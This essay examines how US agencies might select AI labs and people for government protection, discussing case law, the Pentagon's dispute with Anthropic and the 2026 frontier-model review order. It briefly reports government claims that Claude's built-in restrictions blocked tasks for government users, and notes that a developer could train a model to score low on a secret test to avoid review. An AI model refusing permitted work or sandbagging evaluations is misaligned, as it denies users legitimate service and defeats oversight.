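Most of these schemes protect something the government already controls or knows about. It has a record of every federal judge, decides which information is classified, and chooses which crimes to prosecute. But a lab's weights belong to the lab, and officials would have to ask the company who can copy them. The clearance rules, for example, protect only secrets that the government has classified, so a lab could follow them on one network while keeping its best unreleased model on another where they don't apply.

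AI also changes faster than the things these schemes were built around. A vice president serves a four-year term, and a witness's memory of a murder doesn't become obsolete, but a leading model may be worth far less to a thief within a year as better models appear. A list that only Congress can amend would work badly for AI companies. A yearly update like the one for section 9 would be much better, though even that might be too slow for a start-up with a sudden breakthrough.

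Unlike judges, AI labs compete for customers, so a lab could use its place on a protection list as advertising. A confidential list like the one for section 9 makes this harder, but the lab could still mention its place in a private meeting unless the terms forbade it.

The most awkward difference is trust. Bodyguards assume that the person they protect is not the threat, which is usually safe for presidents and princes. But an engineer with access to the weights could be a spy's victim or his accomplice, and officials may not know which. Witness protection is the only bodyguard scheme in this group built for people the government doesn't fully trust. Officials check witnesses' backgrounds, put their duties in a signed agreement, and explain the reasons before ending protection early. An AI scheme could copy those steps without giving anyone a new identity.

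## When a dividing line is arbitrary

Any protection scheme will leave out someone who thinks they belong in it, and that person will probably call the decision arbitrary. The complaint could mean any of four things:

- The line has nothing to do with its purpose. A scheme meant to stop theft might cover only labs in California, although a lab in Texas has equally dangerous weights.
- Officials treat like cases differently. Two start-ups hold the same secret, but only one gets a briefing, because its founder went to college with someone at the agency.
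- The real reason is hidden or improper. Officials tell a lab that they have no staff to spare, when they actually want to punish it for suing them.
- Officials break their own stated rule without a good reason. They offer help to any company with unpublished weights, then refuse one for having too few employees.

Any one of these faults makes a decision arbitrary. The California rule, for example, would be a bad way to stop theft even if an agency published it, applied it to everyone and explained it honestly.

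A rough line, by contrast, serves its purpose but misclassifies some cases, and avoiding those errors would cause more problems than accepting them. A voting age of 18 excludes some well-informed 17-year-olds, but testing everyone's judgement would be expensive and easy to abuse. Lawmakers also have to pick some number, even though nobody can prove that 18 is better than 17 and a half.

Suppose a scheme covers labs that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and one lab stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵. It misses out by 1%, which is far less than the likely error in an outsider's estimate. That is bad luck, but some lab will come closest to qualifying under any threshold, so the lab needs a better argument than how close it came. It would have one if officials knew that the threshold regularly missed labs worth stealing from and could easily fix it, but did nothing. It would also have a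 fair complaint if too much depended on the 1%. Losing a briefing would be tolerable, but losing every form of help would be much harder to defend.

If two labs have identical models, security and enemies, but one has publicly criticised the government, officials who protect only the other are treating like cases differently for an improper reason. Real cases are harder to judge because labs are never identical. If the critic had also leaked a secret briefing, officials would have a good reason to stop briefing that lab, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they stopped because of the leak or the criticism.

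A lottery can be fair, even though it looks like the most arbitrary method of all. If six companies have equally good claims to two emergency cyber teams, drawing names gives each the same chance and prevents favouritism. Oregon used a lottery in 2008, when about 90,000 people signed up for roughly 10,000 places in its public health insurance programme. A draw would be arbitrary if one of the six companies held a far more dangerous model than the rest, because officials would be ignoring the danger the scheme was meant to address.

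### What US law offers those left out

Americans have very little right to government protection. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old in Wisconsin whose father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received reports of abuse for two years but left him with his father. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's due process guarantee limits what the state does to people but doesn't generally oblige it to protect them from each other. The main exception is for people in its custody, such as prisoners.

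In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a Colorado woman had no constitutional right to have the police enforce her restraining order against her estranged husband. He had taken their three daughters, and he killed them after the police failed to act on her repeated calls. State law said that officers "shall" enforce such orders, but the Court ruled against her partly because police have traditionally had discretion over enforcement. A researcher whom the FBI declined to guard would therefore almost certainly lose a claim based only on a right to protection.

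Under a footnote in *DeShaney*, the state may not "selectively deny its protective services to certain disfavored minorities". An agency that warned a lab's white engineers about foreign spies, but not its Chinese American ones, would be in serious legal trouble. But AI companies are not a minority in this sense, and when a law divides businesses by size or product, courts usually ask only whether the line could rationally serve some legitimate purpose. They accept that people with almost equally good claims will fall on different sides, so they would probably uphold even a poor compute threshold.

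A single person who is treated unequally can sometimes sue. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed an Illinois homeowner's claim against her village. Before connecting her to the water supply, the village wanted a 33-foot easement, a right to use a strip of her land, but it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. In 2008 the Court rejected this kind of claim for public employees, because managing staff involves many subjective judgements about individuals. Choosing whom to guard also involves such judgements, so the government would probably rely on the 2008 case.

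The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is more promising. It lets courts set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the test in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling about Anthropic. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or gives an implausible explanation. Courts can also reject an explanation that hides the agency's real reason.

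The Act has large gaps, though. It doesn't cover decisions by the president, or decisions that a statute leaves entirely to an agency. In 1993 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had given the agency a lump sum without saying how to divide it. Security help for AI labs that came out of an agency's general budget might be just as hard to challenge. In a 1988 case, a CIA employee dismissed after he said he was gay could not use the Act, because another law gave the director such broad discretion. He could still argue that the dismissal was unconstitutional. A company that wins under the Act usually gets a new decision, which may be another refusal.

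The First Amendment gives critics better protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish collector's contract merely because he had criticised its officials. To win such a case, a company normally has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The ruling covered only existing business relationships and did not decide whether new applicants have the same protection, so a start-up asking for its first briefing has less certain protection than a lab that already gets them.

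### MetLife

Judges sometimes overturn a designation because officials reasoned badly. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that can place a financial company under stricter supervision if its distress could threaten the whole financial system. The council designated MetLife, a large life insurer, in December 2014. MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation in *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016).

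She found that the council had broken its own published guidance, which said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case, the council assumed the distress had already happened and asked what would follow, while denying that it had changed its approach. It also predicted serious harm to the economy without estimating how much other firms would lose. It refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although a high enough cost could weaken the company.

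An agency choosing which AI labs to protect could easily make the same mistakes. It might promise to consider how likely a theft is, then look only at how bad one would be. Or it might declare that a stolen model would endanger the nation without asking what the thief could already do without it.

The case has limits as a precedent. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, under a new president, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. MetLife was also trying to escape a burden, whereas a lab left out of a protection scheme would be asking for a benefit. Most importantly, MetLife could compare a long written decision with published guidance, but a lab left out of the White House memorandum's partnerships would have neither.

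### Former officials who lost their bodyguards

In January 2025, soon after returning to office, President Trump ended Secret Service protection for John Bolton, his former national security adviser. Within days the government also withdrew guards from former Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, his aide Brian Hook, the retired general Mark Milley and Anthony Fauci, who had helped lead the response to Covid-19. Iran had threatened several of them over the 2020 American strike that killed its general Qassem Soleimani. In 2022 the Justice Department charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with offering $300,000 for Bolton's murder.

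Trump said that former officials could not expect guards for life, and that some of them had made enough money to hire their own. Both points have some merit. Guarding Pompeo and Hook cost about $2 million a month in 2022, and a program that never ends anyone's protection will eventually run out of guards for new cases. But nobody published a finding that the danger had passed. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had reviewed the intelligence and that the threat from Iran was real, and he urged the president to reconsider.

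Bolton, Milley and Fauci had all clashed with Trump, so it is easy to suspect revenge. That explanation fits Pompeo less well, since he had endorsed Trump in 2024. The public evidence doesn't settle the motive, and the rules didn't require anyone to establish it. When a president can end protection without giving reasons, the person who loses it may never find out whether the reason was good or bad. An AI executive with government bodyguards would have to wonder whether he could lose them by criticising the president, and that worry could keep him quiet even if no president ever withdrew protection for that reason.

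### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked for the right to use the models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

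On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to the security of the systems the military buys, or he might compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

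Anthropic had to challenge each law in a different court. Lin ruled for the company in August. She found that officials had retaliated against it for its speech, pointing to a four-page memo that blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's rules required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary, but Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the memo. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

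Lin also found that the government had abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic had no access to models running on military systems, and the government conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Before the dispute, the same department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two restrictions in place. If Lin is right, the designation had all four faults: it didn't fit its purpose, it singled out one of several similar suppliers, officials' real motive for it was improper, and they skipped steps their own rules required.

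The government has a serious case, and it won in the other court, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users, and a recent disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it. Katsas held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured AI regulation. When a threat is urgent, the law lets an agency act before hearing from the supplier, and Katsas found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

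Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the maker of a vital system "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it. A commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier what its terms allow. Declining to buy Claude also doesn't keep it out of other contractors' products, though Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

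The two rulings partly reflect different statutes. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" and includes anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority held that the company's actions matter, regardless of its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as aimed at deceptive acts by people with bad intentions. She warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor willing to enforce terms that the department thinks unreasonable.

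Both courts agreed that the military may choose its suppliers. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer accepted this too, arguing at the May hearing that the government could simply not buy the product. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a real difference from its rivals and a reasonable ground for buying from one of them instead, but it is a much weaker ground for telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain, so its ruling does not justify the wider ban.

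Lin's ruling didn't end the exclusion. The government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026), and the one that the D.C. Circuit upheld was still in force in mid-November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear it because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

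The dispute matters for protection because a company can be a poor supplier to the military and still be a valuable target for spies. Claude's suitability for military use doesn't affect what a foreign state could do with its stolen weights. Some agencies seem to have understood this kind of difference. Lin cites news reports that the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the designation. But the dispute also spread to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release. The center lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Officials could reasonably worry about someone testing a former employer's models, although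 Burns had given up his shares. If protection depended on the same officials' goodwill, a lab in a contract dispute could also lose its warnings about spies.

### Advantages for large labs

Officials can also be arbitrary by being too generous to companies they like. A sensible scheme would give most of its help to large labs, because they hold most of the dangerous models, and that alone isn't favouritism. To check for favouritism, officials could rank companies using descriptions of their secrets and security that leave out their names. If a famous lab ranks lower than it did when it was named, its reputation had raised its rank.

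Large labs also have more chances to shape the rules. SecureWorld reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, and argues that their participation helps define what "safe AI" means for national security. The testing is useful, and the center needs to learn from some companies. But if these companies helped write the entry rules for a protection scheme, they might well make a security department as large as their own the minimum requirement.

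Protected status could be worth money too. SecureWorld quotes the head of a security company, Ram Varadarajan, who expects "geopolitical alignment and national security clearances" to matter as much to a lab's valuation as its computing power. He sells security, so he may exaggerate. Help worth $2 million a year is negligible for a lab that spends billions on computing, but it could exceed the whole payroll of a ten-person start-up. Giving it only to the start-up's largest rival would widen an already enormous gap.

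Eichensehr and Deeks see a broader change in which the government, citing national security, decides which companies succeed instead of leaving that to the market. They warn that profit motives in security decisions create conflicts of interest and could lead to corruption. The government now owns about a tenth of Intel. If it held a similar stake in an AI lab, any warning it gave that lab but withheld from a competitor could raise the value of its shares. Barring officials who manage such a stake from taking part in protection decisions would be a simple safeguard.

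American intelligence agencies are already forbidden to collect foreign firms' trade secrets in order to give American companies a commercial advantage. President Obama imposed the ban in a 2014 directive, and President Biden repeated it in a 2022 executive order. Agencies may still collect such information to protect national security. An agency may therefore tell OpenAI that Chinese hackers are inside its network, but it may not spy on a Chinese lab to find out how it trains its models and pass the method to OpenAI.

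Some warnings fall in between. To explain a distillation campaign to OpenAI, officials might have to describe what the Chinese developer was trying to build, which would also be useful to OpenAI's product managers. And if the same developer was also copying Google's models, briefing only OpenAI would leave Google to bear the losses. Officials could avoid most of these problems by simultaneously warning every company that faces the same attack, and by leaving out commercial details that aren't needed to stop it.

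### Remedies

Published criteria mainly help when officials break their own rules, because nobody can show that officials departed from a rule they never stated. Judge Collyer could hold the FSOC to its guidance only because the FSOC had published it. Published criteria also make favouritism riskier for officials, since a rejected company can check itself against them. They don't help when the rule itself is foolish. How much officials can publish without helping spies is a separate problem.

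Detailed rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI regulation might fare in US courts, warn that administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with AI. Congress could write the purpose into law, for instance preventing thefts that would seriously harm the public, and let an agency update the figures every year in guidance.

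**A rebuttable presumption** allows for cases that a rough line gets wrong. The European Union's AI Act uses one to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and so give their developers extra duties. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which put it in that category. Under Article 52, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

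These rules have applied since August 2025, and they correct mistakes in both directions. But copying them into a protection scheme would reverse the incentives. A European developer above the line wants to get out, so it will supply evidence against its own designation, whereas a lab that gets free security help for being above the line has an incentive to keep quiet. Companies wrongly left out would come forward, but the agency itself would have to find those wrongly included. A presumption would therefore make the scheme grow unless officials had the duty and the staff to check the companies already in it.

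**A right to apply** helps most when officials treat similar cases differently because they have heard of only one. A company or a threatened person could fill in a short form and get an answer within, say, 30 days. Without this right, a founder with a friend at the agency will always have an advantage. The drawback is that applications would form a queue. If 2,000 companies applied in the first year and each form took two hours to read, the work would occupy about two full-time officials, which is affordable. The agency could not afford full technical assessments of all 2,000, so most applications should end with a briefing or a short refusal.

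**Written reasons** make motives harder to hide. An official who has to explain a refusal may notice that the explanation is weak, and a court has something to examine. But officials can write reasons after making up their minds. Lin found that Hegseth had repeatedly stated that no less intrusive measure was available, with no sign that anyone had considered one. To make the statement useful, the official should date it, list the alternatives and explain why each would fail. The official should also compare the applicant with a similar company that got help, which would expose unequal treatment.

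**Periodic review** can catch a dividing line that no longer serves its purpose. The law that created the FSOC requires it to reconsider each designation every year. In 2016 it ended the designation of GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, which had sold most of its business since being designated in 2013. AI labs would get a similar yearly review if their places in the upper tiers expired each year. But officials could also use any review to punish a critic. They should have to give the same reasons for ending protection as for refusing it, and base them on a new threat assessment. They should also give a month's notice, which would have let Bolton and the others arrange their own guards. Only Congress could make such a rule last, because a president can cancel an executive order in a day.

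**An exception for urgent threats** prevents a good rule from producing an absurd result, such as denying guards to a researcher over an incomplete form while someone with a gun is driving to her house. The exception fixes none of the four faults by itself, and it could make several of them worse, since officials might call every favour urgent. It would help to end emergency protection after a set period, such as 30 days, unless the person qualified under the normal criteria.

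An official in a hurry should also be able to assign bodyguards before checking whether someone needs them, but not remove them before checking. Guarding someone who turns out to be safe wastes a month of an agent's time, while withdrawing guards from someone still in danger could get them killed. Secret briefings are different, because a lab employee who is passing them to a foreign service can do more damage every day. Officials should be able to stop the briefings at once, as long as they explain the decision to the lab as soon as it is safe to do so.

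## Who should decide and what the public should be told

Choosing whom to protect involves four jobs: writing the criteria, assessing the threat in each case, deciding whether the case qualifies, and reviewing that decision if someone objects. One agency could do all four quickly and limit how many people see secret information. But if its criteria overlooked a type of start-up, its analysts would never study one, and its reviewers would find that every refusal had followed the criteria.

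The jobs also call for different skills. Writing criteria is partly a political choice about how to spend public money and requires little secret intelligence, while assessing a threat requires a lot. Whoever decides a case has to weigh the threat against a limited supply of guards and cyber teams. A reviewer needs to see the same evidence and be free to disagree.

### How the government selects AI models for review

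American officials already select some AI models for government review. Being selected does not bring a lab guards, vetting help or warnings about spies, because that kind of help falls under the separate White House memorandum of June 2026. But the review process is the nearest guide to how the agencies involved choose when Congress has set no criteria, and the NSA has a central part in both review and protection.

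President Trump set up the process on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, the process has five steps:

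1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with the classified test.
3. The NSA director makes the decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
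5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order states that it authorises no licensing requirement and creates no right enforceable in court. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without authority from an existing or new statute. The order also does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to lawmakers.

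Even the NSA director's role is ambiguous. The order directs officials to "determine the threshold" for covered models and has the director make "such a determination". Read literally, this wording lets the director set the threshold. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, interprets it to mean that the director decides which models qualify. On either reading, a developer can't check the result, because the government hasn't published the test or the threshold.

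The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both helps set the standard and has the final say on which models meet it. No expert outside the government can catch a mistake. A mistake could delay a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one without safeguards.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to hand the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and can't take money from the developers they would assess. A centre would report whether a model exceeded each standard, and the NSA director would still make the decision. The federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

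Outside testers would probably catch technical errors. But these centres depend on Pentagon funding, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a lab in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, such as Anthropic, may not regard the centres as neutral. The NSA would also still help set the standard and make the final decision, which was the original complaint.

The NSA has its own uses for these models, since one that is good at finding software flaws would help it both spy and defend American networks. In August a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). This interest gives the NSA a reason to prefer a low threshold, though it is not evidence that the agency would skew the test.

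### How officials chose the trusted partners

The choice of trusted partners is the part of this process that most resembles a protection scheme, because it hands out a scarce benefit. A bank with early access to a powerful model can find and fix flaws in its software before criminals get a similar tool. De Mooy, a policy consultant, reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that roughly 100 organisations had access by early August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability, and expects researchers and smaller firms to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate.

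A lawsuit has revealed a little more. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the framework, the names of the partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies and should not get the public's blind trust. On 30 October the government listed the 30 records it had found but refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, describes the list in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), and The Information confirms the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

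Of the 30 records, 28 are messages in which officials told AI labs which partners they had cleared. The government says it is withholding the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists. If officials chose most of the partners from those lists, a rural hospital that wasn't already a lab's customer had little chance of being chosen, however much it needed the model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the finished framework, so officials were choosing partners before they had finished writing the rules.

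CISA had a similar problem with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that began in 2021. It never published clear criteria for membership, so a smaller firm couldn't tell whether CISA had rejected it or never considered it. The first members were mostly the biggest cloud and security companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which may have been a sensible place to start because they see attacks on many customers. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that CISA's own advisory committee told it to explain how others could join.

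### Why the framework is secret

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only participating companies would see the details, and others were left guessing about the rules (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

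OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. The request is reasonable because a lab may run many such tests and couldn't practically wait 30 days for each. But the public knows about the request only from press reports and can't tell what else the three companies asked for or whether anyone consulted smaller developers.

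The framework reportedly leaves out open models. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret favours the big companies, which have read it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

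The government's October letter defends the refusal by saying that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The government also cites a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. These are convincing reasons to keep the test itself secret. Campus Technology points out that detailed benchmarks could help criminals improve their own tools, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score low and avoid review.

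These arguments are much less convincing for the framework, a seven-page document that officials had already discussed with a group of companies. De Mooy suggests copying export controls. For decades, the government has published the figures that trigger an export review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. If it did the same here, a developer could predict before training finished whether the rules would apply to a model.

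In June, officials also told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause public reports on the models it reviews while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Which body should do which job

A protection scheme could divide the work better. The table compares six bodies that might take part.

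| Body | What it knows best | Access to secret intelligence | Possible conflict of interest | Most suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Public priorities and budgets | Mainly through its intelligence committees | Donations, and companies in members' home states | Setting the purpose, limits and budget |
| CAISI | Testing AI models | Some | Needs the labs' cooperation | Drafting technical criteria |
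| NSA | Foreign hacking | A great deal | Wants to use the labs' models | Assessing threats to companies |
| FBI | Spies and violent threats inside the country | A great deal | May be investigating the same people | Assessing threats to people |
| Homeland Security | Bodyguards and civilian cyber defence | A good deal | Also enforces immigration law | Deciding who gets scarce help |
| Independent panel | Depends on its members | Only if members have clearances | Members' past jobs and investments | Reviewing decisions |

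Congress should set the purpose and the budget, since a statute stays in force when the president changes, and CAISI could draft the details after asking for public comments. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for trusted partners, with CAISI's parent agency in charge. One weakness is that CAISI has agreements to test several labs' models and would not want to lose them. Public comments would at least let small companies object if a draft suited only the labs CAISI already knew.

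The NSA and the FBI would supply the threat assessments, as nobody else has the sources. They could also send out warnings without committee approval, which would only delay a briefing that takes few resources. But whoever has to find the staff should decide who gets emergency cyber teams and bodyguards. Homeland Security includes both CISA and the Secret Service, so an official there would know what each team or agent would otherwise be doing.

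The Department of Homeland Security would need to fix some problems before it could do the job well. When the Brennan Center reviewed the June order, the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had lost about a third of its staff and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The White House also wanted to cut CISA's budget by another $700 million. The department would also have to keep protection files away from its own immigration officials, or foreign engineers might not apply for protection.

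Dividing the work takes longer and shows secrets to more people. It would not be worthwhile for a briefing, but a second agency's opinion is worth a week's wait when the help is worth millions of dollars a year, provided that emergency protection can start at once.

### What to keep secret and what to publish

| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Home addresses, travel plans and guards' schedules | The few officials who need them |
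| How officials learned of a threat | Assessors, and reviewers with clearances |
| Names of protected people | Officials working on the case, and reviewers |
| Questions in technical tests | The testers |
| Criteria, deadlines and the appeal procedure | Everyone |
| Numbers of applicants, acceptances and refusals | Everyone |
| Total cost of each form of protection | Everyone, if the total doesn't identify anyone |
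| Complaints and their outcomes | Everyone, without names |

Agencies can publish large totals without exposing anyone. The Marshals Service, for example, says it has protected more than 19,000 witnesses and relatives since 1971, which doesn't help anyone find one of them. Small totals are riskier. Suppose three people in AI have government bodyguards at about $1.2 million each, and the published cost rises from $3.6 million to $4.8 million in the year a well-known executive receives threats. Anyone could guess that the executive is the fourth person. Officials could avoid this by combining AI cases with others or by publishing figures in broad bands.

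Publishing refusals is as important as publishing acceptances. If an agency accepted 90% of applications from large labs and 5% from start-ups, there might be a good explanation, but the agency should have to give it. The figures should also show how long applicants have waited for a decision, because an agency can in effect refuse an application by leaving it unanswered.

Spies can steal files that are kept from the public. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review scheme carries a similar danger, because gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems gives hackers another target. A protection office would also hold home addresses and families' names, which is another reason to delete records early.

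### Does naming a protected company help attackers?

China would learn almost nothing if the government disclosed that it protects OpenAI, because Chinese spies already know that OpenAI has secrets worth stealing. Reporters named several of the companies at the August meeting the same day, so the identities of the biggest firms are hard to hide. Visible protection may even deter some attackers, as a visible house alarm does.

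An obscure start-up is different, because if officials protect it for having technology they think is worth stealing, naming it reveals that judgement to thieves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 start-ups have something valuable, and a foreign service has the staff to attack ten. If it picked at random, it would attack 0.2 valuable companies on average. With a published list of the 20, it could attack ten, which is 50 times as many, and the ratio is the same however good the protection is. Real spies read research papers and talk to investors, so they do much better than chance and would gain less from the list, though they would still gain something.

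Naming the people who get protection is worse, because the list would also show which executives don't have bodyguards. A lone attacker who wanted to frighten the industry might choose one of them instead.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from spotting favouritism, because they don't know who got help. The best compromise is probably to publish the names of companies that are already obvious targets, keep start-ups' names secret while they are at risk, and never publish individuals' names without their consent. A start-up's name could be published a few years after its protection ends, when its technology will usually be old. Until then, a reviewer with security clearances should be able to see the whole list.

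The government's commercial reason for withholding the trusted partners' names would not automatically apply to companies that ask for protection. The partners' names came from labs' customer lists, which a lab can fairly want to keep from competitors. A company that asks for protection gives the government its own name, and it could agree to have that name published later as a condition of getting help.

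### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Suppose a ten-person start-up asks for an emergency cyber team and the department refuses. The start-up first needs to know why. The department can't always reveal its evidence, and even a reassuring answer can be dangerous. If it says that no foreign state is targeting the company, a spy among the ten employees would learn that nobody has noticed him. But the department could safely say that the company's method doesn't meet the published test for serious public harm because the method is due to appear in a journal in March. The founder could then reply that she has postponed publication.

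If the department still refused, she could appeal to people with security clearances who had no part in the decision. President Clinton's 1995 order on security clearances is a useful model. It gives people who are denied a clearance as detailed a written explanation as national security allows, and lets them appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. A protection panel could include a retired judge and an AI engineer with no stake in a lab. The panel should be able to order a new decision and, in urgent cases, temporary help.

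The founder would still be arguing against evidence that she couldn't see. British courts deal with this by using special advocates, lawyers with clearances who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. After reading it, they normally can't discuss it with that person, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only she could give. Even so, this is better than letting the department argue alone.

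De Mooy wants similar rights for developers in the model review: written reasons, a way to get any restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority. De Mooy also proposes that developers be free to release a model if officials miss their deadline. The same default would work for cheap protection, such as a general briefing for a company that has waited 30 days for an answer. Assigning bodyguards automatically would be a mistake, because an overloaded office would end up giving them to whoever had waited longest.

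An appeal corrects one decision at a time, and only if the applicant complains. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can look for patterns across many decisions. An inspector general could take 50 accepted and 50 refused cases, hide the names, and ask a new team to decide them again. If the new team accepted many of the refused critics and few of the accepted donors, the inspector general would have a reason to investigate. But each inspector general covers mainly one department, and a single case might involve the NSA, the FBI and Homeland Security. Congress should therefore appoint one inspector general to oversee the whole scheme.

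Inspectors general also depend on the president's restraint. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The scheme's watchdog should therefore report to Congress as well as to the department.

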